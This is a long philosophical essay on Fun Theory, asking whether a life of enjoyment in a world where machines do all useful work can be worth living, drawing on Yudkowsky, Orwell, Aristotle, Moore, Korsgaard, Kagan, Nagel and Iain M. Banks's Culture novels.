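# Fun Theory and the Good Future: Can Enjoyment and Eudaimonia Justify a Life Without Instrumental Purpose?

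## The question: what would people live for if nothing needed doing?

Fun Theory is an inquiry into what would make life worth wanting for people who had already solved their urgent problems. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in a series of online essays in 2008 and 2009, though the underlying puzzle is much older. It would arise, for example, in a healthy, rich population whose members lived for several centuries. Machines would grow the food, set broken bones, design bridges, teach children and do research, all better than a person could. People could still do these things if they liked, but nothing would go undone if they stopped. This is a post-instrumental world, one in which almost nothing useful needs human effort because machines would do it as well or better.

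People often feel that a life like this would need some justification, but they may have at least three different worries in mind. They may doubt that the life is worth living, which is a question about value. They may grant that it is a fine life but doubt, on moral grounds, that its people are entitled to it, perhaps because they took their wealth from others or ignore poor people across the border. Or they may have the psychological worry that these people would feel useless, and that the feeling would spoil everything else they had.

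The answers can differ for the same person. A man who inherits a slave trader's fortune may have friends, music and a garden he loves, and so a life well worth living, but no right to the money that pays for it. A retired nurse may have earned her pension and live pleasantly on it, yet still feel every morning that she is no use to anyone. Conversely, a worker may feel indispensable in a factory whose products go straight to a dump.

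Of the three worries, the psychological one bears on the question of value, because feeling useless is unpleasant and an unpleasant life is, other things equal, a worse life. But suppose the inhabitants lost that feeling, through custom, counselling or a change in how they raised their children. Some people would say that nothing was then wrong, while others would say that the inhabitants were still useless and had merely stopped noticing. Only the second group thinks that being useless is bad apart from how it feels, and much of the disagreement about comfortable futures is about whether they are right.

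### Value, welfare and meaning

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. A dentist's drill has it, and so does most paid work. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. The same activity can have both. For example, a person may cook partly to feed the family and partly because cooking is a good way to spend an evening. In the post-instrumental world, human effort loses nearly all its instrumental value, and the question becomes what final value is left.

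Final value may not be safe from machines, even if they can compete with people only at producing results. Some philosophers hold that a thing can have final value without having intrinsic value, which is the value it has in virtue of its own nature alone. For example, a grandmother's wedding ring may be precious for its own sake because of its history, while a perfect copy is not. If final value can depend on a thing's relations in this way, it might also depend on need. Perhaps a midwife's skill is admirable for its own sake partly because mothers depend on it. In that case, a machine that delivered babies more safely would take away some of the skill's final value along with its instrumental value.

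Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, a division Derek Parfit made standard in 1984, and the opening case looks different under each.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, the inhabitants' lives go well if they feel good enough for long enough, whatever the machines do. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed. The machines' effect on a life then depends on what the person wants. A woman who hoped to cure a disease, and learns that a machine cured it last spring, has what she wanted for the patients but not what she wanted for herself, but a woman who wanted to play the cello has lost nothing. Objective list theorists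 hold that certain things, typically friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most of these goods look secure in the post-instrumental world, but it is unclear whether a person achieves much by doing slowly what a machine would do at once.

Meaning in life is something else again, at least for the many philosophers who distinguish it from pleasure and welfare. It is the worth a life has through its connection to things of value. An essay of December 1943 in the British weekly *Tribune* contains a grim illustration. George Orwell (1943), writing as John Freeman, spoke of men who wore out their lives in political struggles, or suffered torture in the Gestapo's secret prisons, because they wanted a world in which people loved one another. A man who died like that had a life rich in meaning, and by any ordinary reckoning it went terribly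 for him. (An objective list theorist might credit him with a great achievement, but few would say that this made up for the prison.)

The inhabitants of the opening case may have the opposite problem. Their welfare could be very high while it remains unclear whether their lives have meaning, since people usually connect their lives to something valuable by helping to create or protect it, and nothing there needs their help. It is harder to say whether people can connect themselves to valuable things in other ways, such as by understanding or loving them, than whether they would enjoy themselves.

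### Where Fun Theory came from

Yudkowsky was using the name "Fun Theory" and asking many of its questions well before the essays that made them known. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring, whether people would need artificial danger to enjoy themselves, and whether direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure center was the best existence possible. ("Singularity" is a futurist's word for the point at which minds smarter than human ones transform the world.) He wanted only to show that at least one inexhaustible and respectable kind of fun was possible, which would refute the claim that a very long life must become boring. He also saw that some good human emotions depend on a hostile universe, because if things go well enough, nobody will ever have the chance to save a loved one's life.

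The fuller treatment opened with *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* on 17 December 2008 and ran for just under six weeks. Yudkowsky then gathered the posts into a guide, *The Fun Theory Sequence* (2009), and condensed their advice for novelists and futurists in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). Although the official questions sound like jokes ("Are we having fun yet?" is one of them), he had serious uses for the answers. He wanted to answer critics who treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive objection to life extension, and sometimes to the whole Enlightenment hope for a better future. He also feared that people would not work for a future that nobody could imagine enjoying.

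Yudkowsky also saw two more combative uses for Fun Theory. Describing how a benevolent designer would arrange a world would show that no such designer had arranged this one, and so answer theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. He also thought that seeing how many things go into a good life would help people understand how worthless the universe would probably become if a powerful AI reshaped it to suit random goals.

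"Fun" here covers much more than amusement. *Fun Theory*, a page on the wiki of the forum LessWrong (2023), includes love, learning, challenge and aesthetic experience among the things people need, and warns against maximizing just one of them, such as pleasure. This looks like an objective list. Yudkowsky's grounds for it are closer to a desire theory, though, because he argues from what people would, on reflection, want for themselves and others, and he does not think the items have any authority beyond that.

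This lets him answer the demand for justification quickly. If human values have no supernatural source, no outside authority exists to forbid a fun future, and people may simply try to work out what they want. This seems right to me as a reply to someone who feels that pleasure must always be justified by its usefulness, but it doesn't answer the moral worry. Even without a supernatural authority, poor people across the border may have a claim on what the comfortable population owns.

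In the comments on the guide, a reader called Roko raised a different difficulty. If the good future is whatever people want on reflection, it can be only as rich as their wants, and a human mind can hold only so many. If the common ones were satisfied (better work, better love affairs, no aging), most people would have a pleasant world not very far from the present one. Any further improvement would have to serve wants they had picked up more or less at random. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a short description can determine a great deal that nobody has yet worked out, as a brief formula for pi determines its ten-thousandth digit. Finite wants could likewise settle an endless series of further questions. Roko doubted that they do, since the later digits of pi hardly change its value, and the later refinements of a good life might matter as little.

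### Orwell's complaint about utopias

Yudkowsky took part of his problem from Orwell's 1943 *Tribune* essay, which he knew as *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. Orwell noticed that writers can describe hell convincingly but fail whenever they try to describe lasting happiness. He granted that everyone wants to abolish war, dirt, disease and overwork, as H. G. Wells did in his novels of the future, but he could not think of anyone who wanted to live in the worlds Wells described. He found the citizens of William Morris's *News from Nowhere* faintly melancholy. He thought Jonathan Swift was savage and brilliant about human vice, but produced only dreary horses when he tried to invent creatures he admired. Orwell believed the problem extended beyond literature, because he thought one source of fascism was the wish to escape a world that was too rational and too comfortable.

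Orwell's explanation was that happiness depends on contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat, and Christmas comes only once a year. Medieval songs about spring are merry because spring meant fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. The makers of utopias, Orwell wrote, resemble a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. They try to make permanent a relief that was valuable because it was temporary. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and should not try to foresee the good society in detail.

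Orwell's evidence may not fully apply to the opening case, because most of it comes from books and pictures, and a story needs trouble in a way that a life may not. Yudkowsky makes this point himself, and adds that pleasure and pain are different neural systems, so pleasure would probably keep its character in a world without pain. That counts against the strongest reading of Orwell, that happiness is simply relief. But bad storytelling cannot be the whole explanation for why utopias seem unappealing. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, gives the example of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel of a planned community whose members work about four hours a day and may choose a new workplace every morning. Even a bare summary of such a place, without a plot, tends to put people off. And when Orwell asked who would not sicken of feasting, hunting and lovemaking after a few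 weeks, he was asking about living that way rather than reading about it.

Yudkowsky thought that authors write utopias for the wrong audience. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) he described trying to invent a better world that would shock him. One of its rules was that people shouldn't discuss science in public, much as they now avoid spoiling films, so that everyone could have the pleasure of discovery. To his surprise, he found this world more attractive than his sober proposals. He began to suspect that those proposals were good news for people in constant danger of death or injury, but less suited to the daily life of people who were safe. One author's response to a world he imagined is weak evidence, and he added that most frightening changes are bad. Still, his suspicion fits Orwell's toothache comparison well, and it suggests a practical remedy.

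### The test of a typical day

The first law in *31 Laws of Fun* is to imagine a typical day for someone who has been adapting to utopia for a while. A tired and hungry peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but two months later his life may not be much fun. The *Prolegomena* uses ten years instead of two months, though the exact interval hardly matters as long as the relief has had time to wear off. Yudkowsky relies here on the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to get used to improvements, so that a new sports car delights its owner for about a month.

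He pairs the test with a warning about things that people believe they ought to enjoy. His example is singing hymns for ever, which believers can hardly call dull, since they are supposed to like praying. (A commenter on the *31 Laws* who had spent two years at Bible college objected that the hymns come from an earlier part of Revelation than the description of heaven, and that nothing there makes them the sole occupation. The popular picture is what Yudkowsky and Orwell had in view.)

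Applying the test to the opening case means choosing a Tuesday ten years after the last necessary job disappeared, when nobody still wakes up grateful for not having to commute. A defender of this world has to say what a particular woman does after breakfast, with whom, and why she prefers that to going back to bed. If the only answers are absences (no boss, no illness, no bills), the defender has repeated the toothache mistake. The woman has at least something to want from the day if, for example, she is halfway through learning a difficult piece of music with three friends who will notice if she hasn't practiced.

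The test corrects one error of imagination but leaves others in place. A day is a short sample. Yudkowsky himself insists that a series of splendid but disconnected episodes does not add up to a life story, so a life could pass the test every Tuesday and still disappoint as a whole. People also get used to losses as well as gains, and a population that had stopped caring about anything difficult might report that its days were delightful. Their contentment would not persuade a critic who thinks something had gone wrong with them. The test also does not show whether a good day depends on harm done to others, so the slave trader's heir could pass it every morning in his garden.

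## Ends and means: why a chain of purposes must stop somewhere

A woman who spends the morning practicing a difficult piece with three friends has something she wants from her day, but a critic can still ask what the music is for. It feeds nobody, and a machine could play it better. Her defender might say that practice keeps her fingers supple, but then the critic can ask what supple fingers are for. It seems better to ask whether everything worth doing has to be for something else. Aristotle argued in the fourth century BC that not everything can be done for the sake of something else.

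### Aristotle's regress

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, begins with the way some crafts serve others. Bridle makers work for riders, and cavalrymen ride for a general, who wants victory. He ranks the general's aim above the others because people pursue the others for its sake. He adds that it makes no difference whether the aim is a product, like a bridle, or simply the activity itself. His argument that such a series must stop takes up part of one sentence. In full it runs roughly like this:

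1. People choose some things for the sake of something further, as they choose a bridle for riding.
2. Suppose they chose everything in this way.
3. Then behind every aim there would be another, and the series would never finish.
4. In that case desire would be "empty and vain", because people would want each thing only as a way to get another, and the getting would never lead to anything they wanted for itself.
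5. But human desire is not empty in this way.
6. So people choose at least one thing for its own sake.

Aristotle leaves the fifth step unstated, and a thorough pessimist could deny it. But the pessimist would then have to say that all human striving is pointless, including the work of doctors and farmers, which is a much stronger claim than saying that a comfortable life without work is pointless. The third step needs a small correction, because purposes might run in a circle. A man might work in order to eat, eat in order to stay strong, and stay strong in order to work. If he wants nothing else, his desires are as empty as they would be if the chain of purposes went on forever.

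The fact that every chain of purposes stops somewhere doesn't show that everyone has one supreme end, just as the roads out of a town can each stop somewhere without all stopping at the same place. Aristotle did believe in a single highest good, but in this sentence he introduces it with an "if", and he argues for it separately later. The end need not be enjoyment either. A woman may want to know whether her missing brother is alive even though she expects the answer to grieve her. A person can also choose something for its own sake that isn't worth choosing that way, as a miser does with his coins.

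A man takes a job in a ferry company's ticket office. He wants the wages so that he can rent a flat in the town where his sister lives, and he wants to live there so that they can have supper together on Thursdays. If someone asks what the suppers are for, he may say that he likes her company, or he may find the question odd. He could add that they keep him cheerful, which is good for his blood pressure, but he wouldn't give them up for a pill that lowered it further. He would quit the job if he inherited enough money for the rent.

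If he would accept a substitute for something, he probably wants it only as a means. In a post-instrumental world, where machines supplied whatever his wages used to buy, he would probably lose the job but keep the suppers. But a job can serve more than one end. He may also have come to enjoy chatting with the regular passengers for its own sake, and he would lose that along with the job.

Maria von Herbert's letters to Immanuel Kant give some idea of what empty desire might be like. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes how the young Austrian first wrote to Kant in 1791, after a love affair collapsed. She had lived only for the man she loved, and everything else had seemed to her mere "cheap trinkets". In a second letter she told Kant that she felt superfluous and that boredom made her life intolerable. She found the demands of morality too easy to give her anything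 to live for. She had stopped studying science and the arts because she lacked the genius to extend them and saw no need to know them for herself, though she could have understood a great deal of science without adding to it. Langton reads the letters as an eloquent study of depression, so they are poor evidence about what a healthy person without a mission would feel. They do show how much a person loses by valuing learning only for what it contributes.

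### Moore's isolation test

We can know that some ends exist without knowing what they are. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed identifying them by imagining a thing existing alone in the universe and asking whether its existence would be good. This removes any value the thing has as a means, because there is nothing else for it to bring about, so a heap of banknotes or a dentist's drill would immediately fail the test.

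In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore concluded that the most valuable things anyone can imagine are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He thought this was so obvious that it might sound like a platitude, but that people had overlooked its importance for ethics, since only the existence of such things can justify performing any public or private duty. If he is right, the critic of the four musicians has the justification backwards, because music and friendship justify useful work and don't need it to justify them.

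The result of the test depends on how much one puts into the imagined universe, because Moore thought that the value of a whole can differ greatly from the total value of its parts. The emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony may be worth little or nothing in someone who hears no notes, and the same emotion directed at something ugly may be bad. The musicians' morning may seem worth little if the imagined universe contains only their pleasure, but very good if it also contains the music and the company.

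Moore imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable companions, all of them illusory. He judged that a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one where the scenery and companions existed, partly because the person's beliefs would be false. If he is right, how good a life is depends on more than how it feels, even if nobody ever discovers the illusion.

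Moore admitted that the decision rests entirely on reflective judgment, and people who judge differently have no further test to settle the matter. Isolation is also supposed to remove only a thing's usefulness, but it removes the thing's history and its relations to people as well. If either can make something good for its own sake, people using the test will miss that value unless they include it.

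### Two distinctions in goodness

Philosophers have often treated two distinctions about value as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as traditional ways of describing the same kind of value. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separated the two distinctions. Goods are final or instrumental depending on whether people value them as ends or as means, and intrinsic or extrinsic depending on whether their value comes from the goods themselves or from some other source.

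Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one won't accept a plastic parka instead, even if the parka is warmer, and they may put the coat on a list of lifelong wishes next to travel and peace of mind. So they value it partly as an end, even though its value comes from outside it. Nobody would care about coats if human bodies didn't respond to cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on economics and on what it symbolizes.

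Langton thinks Korsgaard's scheme leaves out things we value for the sake of something else without treating them as a means to it. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, because of its association with it, but the ring isn't a means to the marriage. This casts some doubt on using heirlooms, such as a grandmother's ring, as examples of final value. Langton also points out that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do, so being useful is a fact about a thing and not only a way of regarding it.

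On Kant's view, as Langton explains it, everyone values happiness for its own sake, but it is good only in someone with a good will. An impartial spectator takes no delight in seeing a thoroughly bad person prosper. By Korsgaard's distinctions, a person's happiness could therefore be an end, with no further purpose, and still depend on a condition for its goodness. Someone who demands that a pleasant life be useful may really have such a condition in mind, such as that the person deserve it. Aristotle's regress shows that the demand for a further purpose must stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that happiness is good unconditionally.

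Langton thinks desert was Kant's main reason for saying this. On Korsgaard's reading, happiness is good because a person of good will chooses it as an end. Her *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986) distinguishes this "rationalist" account from theories that identify good ends by a psychological state, such as pleasure or desire, and from Moore's view that goodness is a property things have regardless of anyone's interest in them. Langton rejects Korsgaard's account of the source of value. If Korsgaard is right, though, machines pose little threat to that source, because people could still choose ends rationally after people were no longer useful.

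### Can usefulness make something an end?

Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) points to a threat that Korsgaard's account doesn't remove. Kagan argues that philosophers should leave open the possibility that a thing's value as an end depends partly on its value as a means. (By "intrinsic value" he means value as an end, which this report calls final value.) His main example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that people could reasonably value the pen for its own sake, even though it did its important work long ago, and that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it. The pen has this value because it was once so useful, and it would probably lack that value without its history.

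Kagan's other examples include a cook's skills, and if he is right about those, a midwife's skill could lose some of its final value when machines take over her work. How much it would lose depends on whether that value comes from past usefulness, the capacity to be useful, or present usefulness. If past usefulness matters, as with the pen, a retired midwife's skill keeps its value, but her granddaughter, who learns the same skill from the same books after the machines take over, never acquires that value. If the capacity to be useful is enough, the granddaughter loses nothing, because she could still deliver a baby if the machines broke down. They both lose something only if present usefulness matters. Even then, ends that never depended on use, probably including the four friends' music, would keep their value. Anyone who regretted the loss would also have to remember the mothers and babies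 the machines saved.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016), argues that the pen has no final value. Suppose a thing has final value only if its value doesn't derive from the value of something else. On Kagan's account, the pen is valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was good. The pen's value therefore derives from the value of emancipation, so it isn't final. Tucker makes the same argument against two other definitions of final value. One requires that a thing be worth caring about for its own sake, and the other requires that it contribute directly to the value of the world.

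He also applies it to a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, an example from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999). They say that her devoted admirers value the dress simply because it was hers. Tucker replies that it would have a different value if she had been a villain, so its value must derive from the value of her life. He concludes that the pen, the dress and the mink coat have sentimental value, which depends on their capacity to stir people's feelings and is always relative to particular people.

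Tucker's argument depends heavily on his starting definitions. People may admire a retired surgeon partly because her patients' lives mattered, but they don't admire her as a means to anything, and it seems natural to say that they admire her for her own sake. One could loosen the definition of final value so that it can derive partly from other values. Tucker replies that kitchen knives would then have final value too, because a knife's usefulness depends partly on its own shape. His reply shows that the looser definition needs more work, but it isn't a reason to deny what seems true of the surgeon. Most philosophers seem to side with Kagan here. *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a blog post about Tucker's paper, describes the separation of final from intrinsic value as now widely accepted. Tucker does show that the famous examples support this separation less clearly than its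 defenders assumed.

The dispute affects what people would lose by becoming useless. If Kagan's suggestion is right, a skill could lose some of its final value even if nobody minded. If the extra value is only sentimental, as Tucker thinks, it depends on how people feel, and people who felt nothing about the old usefulness would have lost nothing of this kind. (Whether being needed is good in some other way is a separate matter.)

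### Nagel on larger purposes

People who accept that music and suppers are ends may still feel that a whole life of such things needs to serve something bigger. Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, considers a familiar version of this thought, in which a person studies and works to pay for food and housing, perhaps supports a family, and then dies, so it all seems to lead nowhere. On this view, helping other people doesn't solve the problem, because they will die too.

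Nagel answers that chains of justification end again and again within a life, rather than forming one long series in which each activity exists for the sake of a later one. People can reasonably take aspirin because their head hurts, go to an exhibition because they like the painter, or pull a child away from a hot stove, without any further purpose. If someone did supply a further purpose, its justification would also have to end somewhere. And if a finite chain of reasons can't justify anything, it is hard to see how an endless one could.

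Aristotle's argument was about what people want, while Nagel's is about what justifies their actions, and justification may involve more than purpose. A man who visits an exhibition doesn't need a further aim, but he may need an excuse if he had promised to spend the afternoon with a sick friend. Nagel's argument doesn't cover that kind of justification, but it does refute the idea that an afternoon of looking at pictures is pointless unless it contributes to something else.

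Nagel then turns to people who seek meaning by serving the state, the revolution, science or the glory of God. A role in a larger enterprise can make a life significant only if the enterprise is itself significant. If other creatures had bred human beings for food, people would have a role in something larger than themselves, but it is unclear how that role would make their lives meaningful to them. He grants that religious service is different, since believers are supposed to share in the glory of God, whereas animals bred for food don't share in the good they serve. Still, a person who can step back from her own life and doubt its point can also doubt the point of scientific progress or the will of God.

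Nagel thinks ordinary ends are open to this doubt too. Returning to the aspirin, he says one can also ask why people should take trouble over their own comfort. They will swallow the aspirin without waiting for an answer, but the question is still real. For him, life is absurd because people take it seriously while being able to see everything they take seriously as open to doubt. This applies to surgeons and revolutionaries as much as to people who play music all day. So a person's life would be absurd whether or not she did useful work.

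### Are some purposes beyond doubt?

A religious believer may reply that God's purposes differ from other purposes. *cosmic theater of absurd* (2018), a post on the Christian website Triablogue, quotes Nagel's remark that we gain nothing by denying that justifications end within life, where they appear to end, and objects that this begs the question. It says that on the Christian view, God created people for eternity and never runs out of good ideas for the story.

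The objection has some force, because the fact that justifications end somewhere doesn't show that they end at suppers and exhibitions, just as Aristotle's regress doesn't show which ends people ought to have. But the believer needs a reason to place the end further off, and an endless story doesn't provide one. It adds more episodes, which people would presumably find worth living for much the same reasons as before. Nagel makes a related point when he asks whether a life that is absurd if it lasts seventy years wouldn't be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever.

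A believer could say instead that God is goodness itself, so it makes no sense to ask what God's purposes are for. This is a better answer, but it means that some things need no outside justification, so the believer can't object to the suppers merely because they lack one. The believer might reply that everything else gets its goodness from God. But Korsgaard distinguishes the source of a thing's value from whether it is an end. Even if God is the source of all value, a supper with one's sister could be one of the ends that God made good, and then it would need no further purpose.

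Secular purposes may also seem beyond doubt. Hardly anyone seriously doubts that it is good to save a child from a burn, and Nagel included the hot stove in his list of ordinary ends. Saving a million children would be better, but its importance still comes from the children, each of whom would be hurt. In *Natural History of the Good Selections*, Korsgaard (2025) defends the more general view that anything good must be good for someone, and that its goodness must be explained in that way. If she is right, the value of even the largest purpose must depend on how things go for someone.

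The most promising defense of larger purposes may be that Nagel's kind of doubt doesn't matter. Being able to question something is not much of a reason to reject it, and a scientist who can imagine doubting the value of science may have no reason to doubt it. But the same is true of the man who can imagine doubting the value of his Thursday suppers. People also don't have to choose between the two kinds of purpose, and many have both.

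Having only the larger kind of purpose is riskier. An entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose goals all rest on mattering to some greater entity or process, and who loses all direction on discovering that there isn't one. In a post-instrumental world, the process might have been real but already finished. A researcher who had lived only to end malaria would have every reason to celebrate when a machine ended it, but might have no idea what to do next.

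## Can good works justify a pleasant life?

The malaria researcher might go abroad and look for people who still needed help. A whole society could do the same once it had solved its own problems. Some people think it would have to, because they doubt anything else could justify its comfort. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks called such help "good works". He made them the one serious activity of the Culture, the rich society without work where he set much of his science fiction.

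### The Culture and Contact

About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, most of them on Orbitals, artificial rings that circle a star and spin to imitate gravity. They have no money and no laws. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Orbitals and the starships, and simpler machines make whatever anyone wants. People usually live for 350 to 400 years, in excellent health, with glands that release mood-changing drugs on command. In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that human labor there is indistinguishable from play. The Minds don't need people to run the starships, and he described the status of those aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

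The Culture has a branch called Contact that looks for other civilizations, studies them, and sometimes interferes in their history, openly or secretly, for what it believes is their good. Special Circumstances, a small section of Contact, does the work most citizens would rather not think about.

In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, Banks wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". He added that good works were its "sole justification" for the hedonistic life its people enjoyed. Whether that way of life is acceptable is a separate question from whether the people living it feel useful.

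The 1994 essay contains only the psychological claim. Banks thought that people who had got rid of hunger, disease and fear would find it slightly empty merely to enjoy themselves, so they needed Contact to let them feel "vicariously useful". Their usefulness is vicarious because Contact is a small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Similarly, people in a fishing town may be proud of the lifeboat crew. Their pride may cheer them up, but the crew's courage doesn't obviously justify the life of a man who took no part in the rescue. He would have a better claim to a share in it if he had helped to pay for the boat. The Culture's citizens pay for nothing, but they do vote, and its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the war described in *Consider Phlebas*.

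Banks gave a slightly different account in a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014). He said that the Culture goes out into the galaxy to prove to itself and others that its high opinion of itself is justified. At its worst, he admitted, it resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers. But the lady's husband may have helped make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture did nothing to cause most of the misery it tries to relieve.

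This suggests a moral reading of the "sole justification", in which a comfortable society can lose its right to comfort by taking from others or by ignoring them. Banks insisted that the Culture takes from nobody, since even the machines that do its dull work are too simple to suffer. It could still be accused of ignoring its neighbors, and Contact's work would be a defense against that accusation. Yudkowsky instead read the phrase as a claim about value, that the citizens' lives would not be worth living without the good works. He gave three arguments against that claim.

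### Good enough, or in need of change

Yudkowsky quotes Banks's passage at the head of *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay in the Fun Theory series, and says that it puts the Culture in an unstable moral position. His main argument has the form of a dilemma:

1. Either life in the Culture is good enough to be an end in itself, or it isn't.
2. If it is, it doesn't need good works to justify it.
3. If it isn't, people should change it.
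4. So in neither case do good works justify the life as it stands.

The third step assumes that doing good works is different from changing the life, but good works can themselves change it. A woman who is bored by her evenings might start helping at a night shelter and find that she is good at it and likes the people. Her evenings are now much better, and helping others is part of what makes her life good. Yudkowsky could accept this, because her life with the shelter in it may now be good enough to be an end in itself. But the example doesn't help to justify life for most of the Culture, because nearly all its citizens are like her neighbor, who stays at home and is glad that the shelter exists.

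A life can also be worth continuing for the sake of other people even when it is bad for the person living it. Suppose a father works nights in a job he hates, sees no friends, and brings up three children on his wages. He should change his life as soon as he can, but until then the children give him an excellent reason to go on. Yudkowsky says that if the Culture isn't valuable enough for itself, it "might as well not be". That would be false of the father, so Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think it true of the Culture.

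### When the Minds do the work better

The father's children need him, but nobody needs the Culture's humans. Yudkowsky points out that the Minds could do all of Contact's work better and faster without the humans. If the same people would be rescued anyway, and sooner, the rescues can't be why it is good that the humans exist.

Some of his readers disputed the premise. One said that, in the novels, a handful of humans can reliably make the right decision, and that the Minds respect them for it. Even if so, almost all of the thirty trillion people would remain unjustified. The same reader appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything. Humans could likewise do the tasks at which they are least bad and free the Minds for others. Another reader replied with an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000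 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they might make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the materials that support the human could support a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. By comparative advantage, then, people could still do some good, but not necessarily more than whatever else the same resources could support.

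A better objection is that a good deed doesn't stop being good because someone else would have done it. If two lifeguards see a child in trouble and the nearer one swims out and saves the child, she deserves the parents' thanks, even though her colleague would have managed the rescue. But the rescue doesn't explain why it was good to have two lifeguards on the beach that day, since either could have done it alone. And if her colleague was a much faster swimmer, she should have let him go instead.

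The Culture's humans are all worse at Contact's work than its Minds. If they insisted on doing it themselves, they would be putting their own wish to be useful ahead of the people they wanted to help. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. That seems fine, because a second-rate song harms nobody. In the essay, he also suggested that the Culture could adjust how much supervision its factories required to suit the number of people who wanted to supervise them. That is harmless too, but a supervisor who knew about the arrangement could hardly think that her work justified her existence.

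So Yudkowsky seems right about justification, provided the Minds are better at everything that matters. Whether people could still feel useful is a separate question. He thinks "cute little roles" would not satisfy them, and that people with human emotions should therefore not have to share a playing field with superior minds. Banks thought a vicarious role might be enough.

### Running out of victims

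Yudkowsky also argues that rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, because the point is to rescue them as fast as possible and then be finished. He adds that if there were nothing more to life than getting rid of suffering, one might as well get rid of life.

The first of these points is doubtful as a prediction about the Culture. Banks's galaxy contains tens of thousands of species that might one day develop space travel, and evolution will presumably produce more, so Contact might never run out of work. A cause can also last a person's whole life without lasting forever. A doctor who treats malaria for forty years and retires while the disease is still common never has to wonder what she would have done without it.

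But people whose lives were worth living only because they rescued others would have a reason to dread the last rescue. A firefighter can feel a little flat during a quiet month without anything being wrong with him, but something would be wrong if he hoped for a fire. Yudkowsky imagines an altruist who sees this and would rather step in front of a train than ask for more victims just to keep himself occupied.

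Some readers of his essays replied that altruism includes more than rescue. A song, a good meal or a surprise can make people happier even when they are already safe and well, and there may be no limit to the demand. This answers the worry about running out of good works. However, a singer does good by pleasing her audience only if their pleasure is worth having, and they may spend the whole evening just listening. Anyone who gives this reply therefore accepts that a pleasant evening can be worthwhile without being useful, at least for other people.

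### What are the people helped living for?

The same point applies to rescue. Suppose a life is worth living only if it helps others, and Contact ends a famine and saves a farmer's daughter. Her life must then get its worth from the people she helps, and theirs from the people they help. Like the regress of purposes, this chain has to reach somebody whose life is good apart from the help they give, or none of the help does anyone any good. The same problem arises if the chain is a circle. If two neighbors lived only to help each other, and neither enjoyed anything or cared about anything else, it is hard to see what they could do for each other that would matter.

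A defender of good works could say that only comfortable people have to justify their lives, so the starving farmer's daughter didn't have to justify hers. But Contact hopes to make her comfortable too. If a comfortable life without good works isn't worth having, Contact is working to give people lives that aren't worth having. If it is worth having, the Culture didn't need Contact to justify its own way of life.

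The defender might answer that comfort brings obligations, and that the farmer's daughter will owe things when she is rich that she didn't owe when she was hungry. This is plausible, but it concerns what people owe, not what makes their lives worth living. If a man is enjoying a good dinner and hears his neighbor shouting from a burning house, he has to leave the table. Staying would be terrible, however much he enjoyed the food. But his duty to help doesn't make dinners worthless, and he can enjoy tomorrow's without first finding someone else to rescue.

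The best defense of what Banks wrote seems to be that a comfortable society may have no right to its ease while others suffer, unless it helps them. Once nobody is suffering, this duty ends and the good life remains. Banks told Roberts that the Culture could leave the physical universe for a higher form of existence, but has put this off to do what good it can here, because leaving would be selfish.

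Yudkowsky's arguments do little to weaken a duty of this kind. The man at dinner can fulfill it by calling the fire brigade, so it doesn't matter that the Minds are better at rescue. Citizens of the Culture might do their part by voting for Contact's work and making sure it continues. The harder problem is how much the duty demands, because in a galaxy that size someone always needs help, and a person who responded to every emergency would have no time for a pleasant life.

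### Paying one's share

Another objection to a life of leisure is that everyone who takes from a group should contribute to it. The AI Philosopher, an online newsletter, raises this free-rider objection against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described a future without work on the *New York Times* podcast *Interesting Times*. Bostrom gave young children and retired people with money and good health as examples of people who live well without working. The newsletter replies that children will do their share later and that retired people have already done theirs. Its writer admits that he let his friends buy his lunches at school. He says he learned to do his share in a college fraternity, where thirty new members cleared the tables and cleaned the bathrooms every night and made life miserable for anyone who shirked.

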